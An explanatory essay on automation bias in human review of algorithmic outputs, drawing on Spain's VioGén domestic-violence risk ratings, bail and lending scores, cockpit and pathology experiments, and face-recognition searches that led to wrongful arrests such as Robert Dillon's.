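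Albright compared about 131,000 cases from before and after the change. Under the new law, defendants just below the line between moderate and high risk were 12.7 percentage points more likely to be released without money bail than those just above it. The gap was already 6.5 points before the law, so the recommendation seems to have added 6.2. Some judges had ignored the risk levels until the law made them compulsory, and allowing for this could lower the estimate to 4.6 points. Of the defendants just above the line, 16% were released without money bail, so an increase of 4.6 to 6.2 points means the recommendation raised lenient decisions in these marginal cases by 30–40%.

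Release without money bail also rose by about 15 percentage points for people facing minor charges who had no risk factors. Judges could see without a checklist that these defendants were low risk, so it is hard to argue that the recommendation worked by giving judges new information.

Albright says the results are consistent with blame being the reason, but the experiment does not show that it was. Judges may instead have respected the legislature's wishes, since the recommendation came from a statute. They also had to give a reason to depart from it, though a few words such as "flight risk" were enough. Across all low-risk and moderate-risk cases, lenient decisions rose from 31% to a little under half, so judges still rejected the advice more often than they took it.

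*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) studied bail judges facing competitive partisan elections. Just before the vote, these judges were much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, and they went back to normal shortly afterwards. The rate of misconduct before trial changed little.

Judges followed the tool more in the weeks before an election, but it had not become more accurate, so accuracy cannot explain the change. Fear of blame can explain it, because an opponent can easily attack a judge who overrides a warning and releases a dangerous man. Judges may also become harsher before elections whatever the tool recommends, which would make them agree with more of its recommendations to detain. Either way, the change came from public scrutiny and brought no clear gain in safety.

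Following the score does not always protect the reviewer from blame. The Spanish researcher Ujué Agudo told the New York Times that people credit the system when it succeeds, but when it fails they blame a human for not monitoring it properly.

### Workload and the cost of disagreeing

Spanish police were following 101,962 cases at the end of 2024, up 22.3% in a year, according to El Periódico de Ceuta's *Incremento en la protección policial a madres víctimas de violencia de género*. A commander in Seville told the New York Times that his province gets about 20 new cases a day, and a police union said that in some places one officer looks after more than 100 women. With so many cases, a consistent ranking is a sensible way to decide whom to visit first. But an officer with ten minutes for a case will accept an inaccurate rating as readily as an accurate one.

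Lobna Hemid reported her husband to the police in 2022, after he beat her with a piece of a broken shoe rack. She was tired during the interview and wanted to go home. Neighbours had heard her screams but later said the police never interviewed them. The software rated her at low risk, and the officers accepted the rating. Her husband killed her seven weeks later. The officers had little that could have contradicted the rating, because they had only the short interview it was based on.

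Disagreeing also creates work for the officer and other people, which accepting the rating avoids. The Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad makes the protective measures for each level compulsory, so an officer who raises a woman's rating to extreme commits colleagues to guarding her. If the unit lacks the staff, the officer must take the problem to superiors and record it.

Paperwork can also encourage reviewers to accept the score. Many organisations ask for a reason only when the reviewer departs from it, as Kentucky did. This rule discourages careless overrides and leaves a record that others can check, but it also means that a reviewer who agrees with the score never has to defend that choice. Eticas proposes that Spanish officers add a written justification to every VioGén score. Officers would then have to write something whether or not they agreed, though a busy one could still paste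 in the same sentence each time.

### Cut-offs and override monitoring in lending

Lenders have formal controls that make it harder for loan officers to disagree with a score than to follow it. Suppose a bank approves applicants who score 650 or more on a scale where higher is safer. A loan officer who approves someone at 630 makes what lenders call a low-side override, and one who refuses someone at 670 makes a high-side override. The bank typically requires a reason code for each override, sometimes with a manager's signature, and tracks how many overrides each officer makes and how the loans perform.

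The bank has a commercial reason to track overrides. If officers approve many applicants below the cut-off and those loans default more often than the rest, the overrides are losing money. The bank can also learn from overrides that turn out well. But when a low-side override fails, it goes on the officer's record, while nothing records the applicants who would have repaid but were rejected because the officer followed the score.

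Fair-lending law gives American lenders a stronger reason to follow the score, because it forbids them to treat applicants differently on the basis of race, sex and certain other characteristics. If a lender refuses everyone who scores 630, an examiner finds no difference in treatment at that score. Once officers make exceptions, the examiner can ask who gets them. If officers approve 8% of white applicants just below the cut-off and 3% of Black applicants with the same scores, the bank has to account for the gap, even if there was a sympathetic reason for each exception.

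The joint fair-lending examination procedures that American bank regulators issued in 2009 listed a relatively high rate of overrides among the warning signs of discrimination, along with files that did not clearly document the reasons for exceptions. A bank that wants to avoid examiners' scrutiny therefore has reason to keep overrides rare. A loan officer who knows that an applicant starts a better-paid job next month must weigh making a good loan against completing a form, obtaining a signature and raising the bank's override rate.

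### When a rating becomes evidence for the next decision

A rating gains further authority when it reaches someone who did not see how it was made. In 2016, Stefany González Escarraman went to the police near Seville after her husband had punched and choked her. The officers interviewed her for about five hours, and the software rated her risk as negligible. The next day a judge refused her a restraining order, citing that rating and her husband's lack of a criminal history. He stabbed her to death about a month later. The Star reports that in 2020 her family won a verdict against the state for failing to assess the risk adequately and protect her.

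The judge cited the rating and the man's clean record as two reasons, but they may have overlapped. The published VioGén form asks about the man's criminal record, so a clean record would lower the rating and then count again as a separate reason. Corroboration has to come from evidence independent of the rating, such as a medical report or a neighbour's account. Police have wrongly arrested people after a similar mistake with face matches.

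People can also use a rating to answer a question it does not address. In 2018 a woman in Castellón asked a judge to stop her husband from seeing their two daughters. The judge refused, partly because the police had rated the case as low risk, but the rating estimated the risk of further violence against the mother. Seven months later the husband killed both girls. Catanzaro reports that, according to the mother's lawyer, the ministry did not adapt the forms to the danger to children until this case.

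Ratings also go out of date. After the attack in 2022, Hemid obtained a restraining order, which her husband largely ignored. When her brother-in-law asked her lawyer for help, he was told that the police would do nothing because her risk score was low. Her husband's defiance of the order was new evidence and should have prompted a new assessment.

Official guidance gives little support for using ratings in this way. The Gabinete de Coordinación y Estudios' *Guía de procedimiento de la valoración policial del riesgo* (2020) says an assessment is meant to help professionals decide and never proves the facts a woman has reported. Some judges treat ratings with that caution. María del Carmen Gutiérrez, who hears such cases in Málaga, told the BBC that VioGén is only one element in her decisions. She sometimes grants restraining orders to women with negligible or low ratings, and sometimes finds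 no danger when the rating is medium or high.

Credit scores also pass from the agency that produces them to the lender that applies them. In the SCHUFA case, the European Union's highest court held that a score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

### The 2025 overhaul

The Spanish government announced a new version, VioGén 2, in January 2025. The new version abolished the "negligible" risk level and required police to enter more information about each woman, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). The new protocol took effect on 30 June 2025. The software now assigns one of four risk levels, and the report sent to the judge and prosecutor lists the answers along with the result. A judge can therefore see the answers behind a rating but still not how the software weights them.

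Abolishing the lowest label removes a word that could mislead a judge, but it does not by itself make the assessment more accurate. A woman who would have been rated at negligible risk may now be rated at low risk on the same answers. The ministry says it has also improved the calibration, but the Blavatnik School of Government found that the ministry had published no further technical details by August 2025.

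In March 2026 Madrid's regional government asked for a review of the new protocols because three of the last four women killed in the region had been rated at low risk (Comunidad de Madrid, 2026). Four deaths are too few to judge a system by. About 85% of active cases were at the lowest levels in November 2024, so three out of four is roughly what one would expect even if ratings were assigned at random in the same proportions. This figure alone therefore cannot show whether the VioGén 2 overhaul worked or failed.

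### The case for uniform scores

Rules that discourage overrides also restrain prejudice. Before VioGén, investigations depended on "the experience of the policeman", according to Antonio Pueyo, a psychologist who has advised the programme. A woman who reported an attack late at night might meet a young officer who had never handled such a case. VioGén's form at least requires the officer to ask about weapons and threats. Courts without such a standard can differ widely, and Medina says some Spanish jurisdictions are much more likely than others to grant restraining orders.

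The argument for a fixed cut-off is especially strong in lending, where first impressions can sway a loan officer. With a cut-off, people with the same score get the same answer. If officers can freely override it, the people they find easiest to sympathise with may get most of the exceptions. Research that Albright cites suggests decision-makers respond differently to the same algorithm depending on a person's age or socioeconomic status.

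A bank that forbids overrides removes only the bias that its reviewers would add. If the score overstates one group's risk, the bank will apply that error to every member of the group. Its override statistics won't show the error, so it has to test the score separately by comparing predicted and actual defaults within each group.

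## What automation bias is and how it is measured

Officials and lenders can accept a score for good or bad reasons, so a high acceptance rate can't show that they trust it too much. To study excessive trust, psychologists needed a task in which following the machine was clearly a mistake. They used cockpit tasks, in which a pilot can check the computer's messages against the instruments.

### The cockpit experiments

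Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term "automation bias" in the 1990s for the habit of using a machine's output as a shortcut instead of looking for information and weighing it. The best-known test is in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999). Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, appears to describe the same experiment in more detail.

Eighty students each sat at a simple flight simulator. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. They pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to press. These students knew the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

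Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%). Of the 39 students in this part of the analysis, nine followed all six and one followed none.

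An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when a police officer gives a woman in danger little protection because the software rated her risk as low. A commission error is acting on a wrong output, as when an officer arrests the wrong person because a face search returned them as a candidate.

Skitka and colleagues write in their abstract that students without the aid did better. They probably mean on the events where the aid failed, because students with the aid gave more correct responses over the whole session (88.67 versus 83.68). Students with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses than students without it on the 88 events that the aid handled correctly, and about six fewer on the other 12. If students behaved the same way with a worse aid, it would stop improving their overall results once it failed on about a fifth of events.

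The students thought the aid was fallible, but they still obeyed most of its wrong instructions. They guessed that it announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds.

Professional pilots did something similar in simulated flights described in Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). The warning system falsely indicated an engine fire, and nearly all of the pilots shut down the engine, even though the researchers had reminded them beforehand that five other indicators could confirm a fire. They later wrote in a questionnaire that the warning message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

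In a study of pilots by Mosier, Skitka and Heers, some also remembered cues they expected but that had not been there. A reviewer's sincere statement that she checked the other evidence is therefore weak proof that she did. Making the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors, but the researchers made that comparison afterwards, and careful people may be more likely to feel accountable.

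Skitka also tested remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Neither adding a second person nor adding the word "Verify" to every instruction made a significant difference. Students whose training explained omission and commission errors obeyed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

### Where attention goes

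Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey (2010) attribute these errors to how people divide their attention. Someone with several tasks gives less attention to the one that a machine usually handles well and more to the ones that need a person. This is mostly sensible, and the habit grows stronger the longer the machine works without failing. When the machine fails, the person may not look at the instrument that shows the failure, or may look without taking in the reading. This inattention can produce either kind of error. Experts are susceptible too, and practice alone does not eliminate the problem.

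The account fits the students, who had to keep steering throughout, more obviously than it fits a loan officer with a single file on the screen. But Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, note that a review by Lyell and Coiera (2017) found automation bias in single tasks too, and linked it to how hard the output was to verify. A loan officer can check a salary against a payslip in a minute, but has no comparable way to check a default probability of 12%.

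Alberdi et al. (2009) warn that the word "over-reliance" can mislead people about the causes of these errors. Organisations tend to respond with training or new procedures, which do not address every cause. For example, if a reviewer never saw the contrary evidence, training them to trust the machine less is unlikely to help, but a better screen layout might.

### Complacency, anchoring and attitudes to algorithms

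Complacency means monitoring a machine too little. Researchers disagree about whether it differs from automation bias, and Romeo and Conti treat the two as one. The distinction is still useful for reviewers because either can occur without the other. A reviewer who stops checking a model during a month in which it makes no mistakes has been complacent but has made no wrong decisions. A reviewer who checks every file but accepts an output despite noticing strong evidence against it shows automation bias without complacency.

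Anchoring is the tendency to shift an estimate toward a number seen beforehand, even if that number is irrelevant. A loan officer who would have put an applicant's risk of default at 25% might settle on 18% after seeing a model's estimate of 12%. Anchoring doesn't depend on the number coming from a machine, since a colleague's guess of 12% could have had the same effect.

Algorithm appreciation is the tendency to accept advice more readily from an algorithm than from a person. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people moved their answers about 30% of the way towards advice in general, and about 45% of the way towards an algorithm's advice. Giving an algorithm's advice extra weight is a mistake only if the algorithm doesn't deserve it.

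Algorithm aversion, the opposite attitude, can lead people to reject good advice. McCarley notes in *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* that people tend to disregard imperfect aids even when the advice might help them. But a stated dislike of algorithms does not reliably predict behaviour. Romeo and Conti describe a 2021 experiment in which radiologists rated diagnostic advice as lower in quality when it came from AI, but still relied on it.

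Automation bias is hardest to distinguish from justified deference, which means giving a machine's output the weight its track record warrants. The two can look identical, since in both cases the reviewer reads the output and accepts it. To tell them apart, a researcher has to know how accurate the model is and what else the reviewer could have found out.

### Measuring reliance

In a typical experiment, the researcher records a participant's first judgement, shows the machine's advice and then records the final judgement. The cases in which the first judgement and the advice disagree are the informative ones. The over-reliance rate is how often participants switch to the machine's answer when their own was right and the advice was wrong. The under-reliance rate is how often they keep their own answer when it was wrong and the advice was right.

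Many researchers use a simpler measure, the share of wrong outputs that people accept. It does not require recording people's judgements before they see the output, but it includes people who would have made the same mistake alone. If an officer would have picked the wrong face without the software, the software's suggestion did not cause the error.

For numerical estimates, researchers often calculate the weight of advice, (F − I)/(A − I), where I is the initial estimate, A the advice and F the final estimate. If a loan officer's initial estimate is 10%, the model's is 30% and her final estimate is 20%, the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely. A weight of 0.5 is not in itself a sign of bias, because averaging is sensible when two independent judges are equally accurate, and a higher weight is sensible when the model is more accurate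 than the person.

Asking people for a first judgement, before they see the AI's suggestion, may change the behaviour under study, because someone who has already committed to an answer may defend it. Many loan officers and judges see the score first. In one of the experiments that Romeo and Conti review, people who saw the AI's suggestion before forming a view were significantly more likely to follow it when it was wrong. Experiments that ask for a first judgement may therefore understate over-reliance in ordinary work.

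Acceptance rates also don't separate sensitivity from the criterion, the two quantities in signal detection theory. Suppose that, without software, an officer says "match" to 80% of photograph pairs that show the same person and 20% of pairs that don't. When the software labels pairs as matches, the officer says "match" to 90% of the same-person pairs and 34% of the others. The officer finds more true matches, but their sensitivity, the ability to tell the two kinds of pair apart, has not improved. The label has only lowered their criterion, the amount of resemblance they require before saying "match". If the figures had moved to 90% and 10% instead, the officer's sensitivity would have improved.

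Such a shift can be reasonable, since a "match" from accurate software is evidence and should make an officer more willing to say "match". The officer is biased if the shift is larger than the software's accuracy and the other evidence justify.

### Pathologists and a wrong second opinion

Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later the experts repeated the estimates with an AI system's figure on the screen. The AI was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value, because one kind of genetic test needs at least that share of tumour cells.

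In 67 of the 560 aided judgements, an expert crossed the 25% line to agree with the AI. The change corrected a wrong answer in 29 cases and made a right answer wrong in 38. Rosbach and colleagues report the rate of automation bias as about 7%, which is these 38 cases divided by all 560 aided judgements.

That percentage is a share of all 560 judgements, but in most of them the expert could not make this mistake, because the AI was right or the expert had already been wrong. If a correct expert faced wrong advice in, say, 150 cases, the experts gave way in a quarter of them. However, the experiment had no group that judged the images twice without AI. People often give different answers to the same question two weeks apart, so some of the 38 changes may have had nothing to do with the advice.

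The experts' typical error also fell with the AI, from about 14 percentage points to 12. Estimates can improve on average even when more answers are spoiled than corrected, because an expert who moves from 60% to 50% when the truth is 45% gets closer without crossing the cutoff between a wrong answer and a right one. But everyone had the AI in the second round, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

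The experts could partly tell good advice from bad. They gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their own first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. Some of that gap may again come from taking a second look, which can bring an expert closer to the truth without the AI's help. Still, a weight of 0.30 means that the experts also moved their answers towards bad advice.

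Half the judgements in each round had a ten-second countdown. There were 19 spoiled answers with the countdown and 19 without, but the average error was larger with it, at about 28 percentage points compared with 19. With so few cases, that difference is only suggestive. More experienced experts relied on the AI less, which protected them from its mistakes but could also lead them to ignore it when it was right.

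### A model that is right 92 times in 100

Suppose a model makes 100 yes-or-no decisions and gets 92 right. A reviewer corrects four of the eight errors but also wrongly overrules 10% of the 92 correct outputs, or 9.2 on average. That leaves an average of 92 − 9.2 + 4 = 86.8 correct decisions, fewer than the model got right without review.

The reviewer's under-reliance causes more errors than her over-reliance, even though its rate is lower. She rejects a tenth of the 92 correct outputs, which adds 9.2 errors, and accepts half of the 8 wrong ones, which leaves four. If she still corrects the other four, review reduces the total number of errors only if she wrongly overrules fewer than 4 of the 92 correct outputs, or about 4.3%.

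If the model is right with probability a, and the reviewer overrules a share h of its wrong outputs and a share f of its right ones, the final accuracy is a(1 − f) + (1 − a)h. Review improves on the model only when f/h < (1 − a)/a. This condition is harder to meet when the model is more accurate, even though there are fewer errors to find. With a = 0.92, the reviewer must be more than 11.5 times as likely to overrule a wrong output as a right one. With a = 0.99, she must be more than 99 times as likely.

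Someone who accepts every output gets 92 decisions right, over five more than this reviewer. Whether that person is biased depends on the evidence available. Accepting everything was the best policy if nothing in the files could have revealed the eight errors. But if four of the files contained a document that plainly contradicted the output, a careful reader would have caught those four errors, and missing them is a sign of automation bias. The students in the simulator had this kind of evidence, because a reliable gauge contradicted each wrong instruction.

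A researcher can also vary the model's accuracy to see whether reviewers become more sceptical of a less reliable model. A reviewer who follows a 60% accurate model as readily as a 92% accurate one is not responding to reliability, even if most of her decisions with the better model turn out well.

The calculation changes if some errors do more harm than others. In the table, an error left in place is a model mistake that the reviewer accepts, and a wrong override is a correct output that she overturns.

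| Relative harm | Total harm without review | Total harm with this reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Both errors count 1 | 8 | 13.2 |
| An error left in place counts 10, a wrong override 1 | 80 | 49.2 |
| An error left in place counts 1, a wrong override 10 | 8 | 96 |

The middle row might describe a face search in which accepting a wrong match puts an innocent person in jail, while rejecting a correct one loses the police a lead they can replace. The reviewer is worth having in that case even though she lowers the number of correct decisions. Given how much harm each error does in that row, she could overrule up to about 43% of the correct matches before review did more harm than good. Apparent algorithm aversion may therefore be a sensible response to the harm that one kind of error causes.

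### What the reviews found

The best-known figure in the research is that wrong advice from a computer raises the risk of a wrong clinical decision by 26%. Writers usually credit it to a review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012), although Rosbach and colleagues cite the 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera. The increase is relative, so if clinicians make the wrong decision in 20% of cases on their own, wrong advice raises that to about 25%, not 46%. The figure also comes from older clinical software, so it does not apply to every reviewer and machine.

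Romeo and Conti found 35 more recent experiments, published between 2015 and April 2025, with 19,774 participants. Healthcare was the most common field. Some of the effects are far larger than 26%. In one study of 27 radiologists reading mammograms, the least experienced were right 79.7% of the time with correct AI advice and 19.8% with wrong advice. Accuracy among the most experienced fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. These gaps include the benefit of correct advice as well as the harm of wrong advice, so they overstate the harm. To measure the harm alone, researchers would have to compare the radiologists' accuracy with wrong advice to their unaided accuracy.

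Across the studies, professional experience reduced automation bias most consistently, but did not eliminate it. Knowledge of AI had a less consistent effect. In an experiment with 9,000 people, those who knew very little about AI tended to reject its advice, those with moderate knowledge relied on it too much, and those who knew the most came closest to relying on it appropriately. Explanations from the AI often did not reduce automation bias.

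Three of the studies found no automation bias. Their participants, who included 124 police officers in one study, showed confirmation bias: they accepted recommendations that fitted what they already believed and doubted the others. Romeo and Conti respond that confirmation bias cannot explain why people sometimes follow wrong advice that they say they distrust. Some reviewers may show automation bias and others confirmation bias. A study that counts only how often people agree with wrong outputs cannot distinguish between them, because a reviewer who already held the mistaken belief would also agree.

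The selection of studies also favors findings of over-reliance. Romeo and Conti searched for studies of automation bias, over-reliance and cognitive biases, and left out those that dealt only with whether people accept AI or how well they calibrate their trust in it. These criteria could easily exclude an experiment about people ignoring good advice. The review is therefore good evidence that over-reliance occurs in many fields, but it cannot show whether reviewers over-rely more often than they under-rely.

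The International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment by a large international group of experts, defines automation bias as trusting AI outputs without sufficient scrutiny. How much scrutiny is sufficient depends on what a check could reveal. The report lists the bias among the risks AI poses to human autonomy and describes the evidence as early.

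## How a face-recognition result becomes an identification

A police officer who receives a face match has no reliable gauge to check it against, unlike the students in the flight simulator. She can compare the two photographs by eye and look for other evidence in the case. How much her check adds depends on how the software selected the face and how well people can tell strangers apart.

### From a photograph to a list of candidates

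A one-to-many search starts when an operator uploads a probe image, the picture of the unknown person. The software finds the face and converts it into a template, a list of typically 128 to 512 numbers (Carragher and Hancock, 2022, *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*). It then compares this template with the template of every photograph in the database.

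The neural network that Carragher and Hancock used compares two templates by the angle between them. If the templates are a and b, the similarity score is

cos θ = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

To find a · b, the software multiplies each number in one template by the number in the same position in the other, then adds up the products. The length |a| is the square root of the sum of the squares of a's numbers. For example, the three-number templates (1, 2, 2) and (2, 1, 2) give a score of 8/(3 × 3), or about 0.89, while (1, 2, 2) and (2, −2, 1) give 0. The highest possible score is 1. Developers train the network so that two photographs of the same person score high and photographs of different people score low.

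The software then sorts the scores and shows the operator the candidates with the best ones. Some systems return everyone above a threshold, and others return a list of fixed length. *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages* (Naser, Tessitore and colleagues, 2026) describes the Italian police's software, which searches more than 10 million images and always returns 50 candidates, each with a similarity percentage. The software never declares a match. The operator looks through the candidates four or eight at a time, opens any of them side by side with the probe image, and decides whether one is the person. Unless the database holds several pictures of that person, at least 49 of the 50 candidates are wrong.

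### What "93% match" means

A percentage that looks like a probability can be just a rescaled score. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, used a free program that gives the distance between two faces as a number from 0 to 1. They subtracted this distance from 1 to show people a similarity percentage, so a distance of 0.75 became 25%. The program classified a pair as a match if the distance was no more than 0.40, or a similarity of at least 60%. This calculation does not measure how often pairs with a given score show the same person.

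A match can be certain even when its similarity score is low. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) report the scores that a face-recognition network gave to 78 pairs of photographs. The lowest score for a pair showing the same person was 0.42, and the highest for a pair showing different people was 0.39, so every pair in that set scoring 0.42 or higher was a true match. In a database of millions, however, a stranger's photograph might score 0.93.

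An investigator who reads "93% match" usually can't turn that score into a probability that the person is the culprit, because the investigator doesn't know how many innocent people in the database would score as high or how likely the culprit is to be in the database.

### Why large databases return lookalikes

Suppose a database holds the faces of 10 million people, and the match threshold is so strict that only one in a million comparisons between strangers produces a false match. At a border gate, which makes a single comparison, the software would hardly ever mistake a stranger for the passport's owner. A search of the database makes 10 million comparisons, so it produces about ten false candidates (10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000), whether or not the culprit is in the database. If he isn't, all the candidates are innocent people who look like him.

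Suppose also that there is a 50% chance that the culprit is in the database, and that the software finds him 90% of the time if he is. A search then returns on average 0.45 true candidates and ten false ones, so a candidate chosen at random has about a 4% chance of being the culprit (0.45/10.45). The top candidate should have a better chance, since the right person usually scores higher than a lookalike, but a blurred probe image reduces this advantage.

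A threshold strict enough for one-to-one matching can be useless for a search. Carragher and Hancock note that Europe's border agency requires automated gates to accept fewer than 0.1% of people whose faces do not match their passports. At a rate of 0.1%, a search of 10 million faces would return 10,000 false candidates.

The false candidates also tend to share the sex, age and race of the person being searched for, because algorithms are more likely to confuse people who are alike in these ways (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020, *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American agency that tests face recognition software, reported in 2019 that many algorithms made false matches 10 to 100 times more often in some demographic groups than in others. If the false match rate for one group in the illustrative database were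 ten per million, a search for a member of that group would produce about ten false candidates from one million of its members, as many as the whole database produces at the ordinary rate.

### Test photographs and surveillance footage

Published accuracy figures often come from good photographs. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) describes an older NIST test in which developers' programs searched 1.6 million police mugshots, using other mugshots as the probe images. The leading programs placed the right person among the top ten candidates in 80% to 97% of searches. Software has improved greatly since then, and the British laboratory's more recent figure for searches of custody images is over 99%.

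A mugshot or driving-licence photograph usually shows a person facing the camera in even light with a neutral expression. A surveillance camera may show the same person from above, in shadow, turned away and only a few dozen pixels wide. The software still produces a template, but the template contains less information about the face. Kokje and colleagues note that even the best systems perform poorly when images are low-quality or badly lit. An investigator who knows only how accurate the software was in tests on mugshots can't tell how much less accurate it is on a surveillance image.

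Poor images also make the operator's job harder. If shadow hides the distance between a man's eyes and the shape of his jaw, neither the software nor the operator can use those features, so both may make the same mistake.

### Choosing from the list

White and colleagues tested how well people review candidate lists at the Australian passport office, where staff use face searches to find applicants who already hold a passport under another name. The researchers compared real application photographs with more than a million passport images and kept the eight most similar faces for each. In half the lists, they replaced the least similar face with an older photograph of the applicant. Participants had to find the applicant or say that none of the eight faces matched.

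The 36 students in the first experiment were right on only 45% of the lists for adults and 39% of those for children. Someone who answered "none of them" every time would have been right on 50% but would never have caught a fraud. According to Carragher and Hancock's summary of the results, participants correctly rejected only 45% of the lists that did not contain the applicant. From the other 55%, they picked someone who looked similar and who, in a police search, would be an innocent suspect.

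The task was hard partly because the two photographs of each adult were taken almost ten years apart on average, a gap that not every search involves. It was also hard because the software had already removed the faces that were easy to reject. The software does this in every search, so choosing from its list is harder than comparing two faces picked at random.

Practice did not help much in a second experiment, where 24 passport officers who checked such lists as part of their daily work were about as accurate as 48 untrained people. Seven specialist examiners, who had more training and did detailed face comparisons for much of the day, were 20 percentage points more accurate. That is a small sample, and the examiners may have been good at the task before their training.

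The layout of the list may also affect how often people pick the wrong face. Naser and colleagues gave 180 untrained people lists of 50 faces. Half the lists did not include the face they were looking for. Participants wrongly picked someone less often when they saw a whole group of faces at once than when they saw them singly or in fours. Eyewitness research has tended to find fewer false picks when witnesses see photographs one at a time. Witnesses have to rely on memory, but an operator can keep looking at the probe image, so a rule that works for line-ups may not suit candidate lists.

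### The case of Robert Dillon

A lawsuit in Florida shows how a doubtful candidate can turn into a suspect. The main source is ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), which lawyers from the American Civil Liberties Union and a private firm filed for Robert Dillon in July 2026. No court had tested its allegations at that point. Dillon wants damages and changes in police policy, according to the ACLU of Florida.

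Shortly before midnight on 2 November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach repeatedly asked a girl under twelve to leave with him. The next morning an officer watched the security footage and added two pictures to his report. The ACLU alleges that he took them by photographing the computer screen with his phone, and that they showed a face partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. Scott O'Connell, who led the investigation, allegedly sent these pictures to other police agencies, although he had the footage itself.

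A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran a face search. On 15 December O'Connell wrote in his notes that the photographs had "revealed a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon, a commercial crabber who lived in Fort Myers, more than 300 miles away. According to the ACLU, the sergeant did not tell O'Connell how many other candidates there were, how they had scored, or that the images were poor, and there is no sign that he asked.

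O'Connell phoned Dillon the same day. Dillon recalls telling him that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach, only passed its exit on the highway, and that he had a scar running from his hairline to his nose. He says O'Connell replied that he was convinced it was Dillon. In January O'Connell asked for records from automatic licence plate readers, which had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles in the county on the day of the incident or the day before or after. Police also showed six photographs to the restaurant manager, who picked Dillon and wrote that she was 100% sure.

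The investigation then made no progress for six months. At the end of July 2024, O'Connell applied for an arrest warrant, and a judge signed it the next day. Police arrested Dillon at home in front of his wife and held him overnight. Prosecutors dropped the charges after several months.

The judge read about the "93% match" and the manager's choice. The ACLU alleges that O'Connell left out the following:

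- the licence plate results
- Dillon's denial and his description of the scar
- the poor quality of the photographs
- the department's own rule that face search results are only investigative leads
- the manager's statement that the man was a regular customer, and the fact that Dillon lived more than 300 miles away

These omissions differ in importance. The licence plate search could not have cleared Dillon, since plate readers miss cars and a suspect can travel in someone else's. The scar might have cleared him, unless the pictures were too dark to show it. The manager's remark was the most damaging to the case, but the police ignored it while relying on her identification. She said she had seen the man in the restaurant several times, which was why she was confident in her line-up choice. If he was a regular, he was very unlikely to be a man who lived five hours away.

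Police could also have looked for evidence that did not depend on the search. The ACLU believes the man ordered through a phone app or online, because the footage shows him collecting food he had not ordered at the counter. Such an order would probably have left an account name, phone number or payment record. If he was a regular customer, older security footage might have shown his face more clearly. The lawyers allege that police asked for neither the order records nor the older footage.

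### Why the line-up added so little

The warrant application presented the manager's choice as support for the face match. But Dillon's photograph was in the line-up only because the software had found that he looked like the man in the footage. The other five people, known as fillers, were chosen to resemble Dillon. A witness who remembered the culprit well would tend to choose Dillon even though he was innocent, because he probably looked more like the culprit than the fillers did.

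Corroboration has to be independent of the machine output. A witness's choice from a lineup supports guilt only to the extent that she is more likely to pick a guilty suspect than an innocent one. Suppose she picks a guilty suspect 60% of the time. If an anonymous tip led police to the suspect, an innocent one would look no more like the culprit than the fillers do, and she might pick him 10% of the time. Her choice would then be six times as likely if he were guilty as if he were innocent. If a face search led police to him, an innocent suspect would be a lookalike, and she might pick him 50% of the time, making her choice only 1.2 times as likely if he were guilty.

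In the illustrative search of 10 million faces, a candidate had about a 4% chance of being the culprit. Evidence with a ratio of six would raise that to about 21%, and evidence with a ratio of 1.2 to about 5%. The figures for the witness are invented, but the problem they illustrate arises even with a careful witness, an honest officer and a perfectly run line-up.

Police have always put some people in line-ups because they fitted a description, and a witness may pick out an innocent lookalike. A search of millions of photographs makes this problem much worse, because it can find an innocent person who looks more like the culprit than anyone an officer would come across by chance. The ACLU reports that Detroit and Indiana now forbid an arrest based only on a face search followed by a photo line-up.

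### Known wrongful arrests

In July 2026 the ACLU counted 15 publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States that followed incorrect face matches. In more than half of these cases, a witness picked the wrongly matched person from a set of photographs. In others, including those of Nijeer Parks in New Jersey and Alonzo Sawyer in Maryland, an officer confirmed the false match by eye.

Many of the people lived far from the crime. Police in Tennessee arrested Angela Lipps in July 2025 at the request of police in Fargo, North Dakota. Jalil Richardson of Charlotte, North Carolina, spent nearly three months in jail after the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office, which had also run the search in Dillon's case, matched him to a car theft. One would expect long distances when police search very large databases, because the search can find a lookalike anywhere the database covers. Distance is also one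 of the easiest warning signs for a reviewer to notice.

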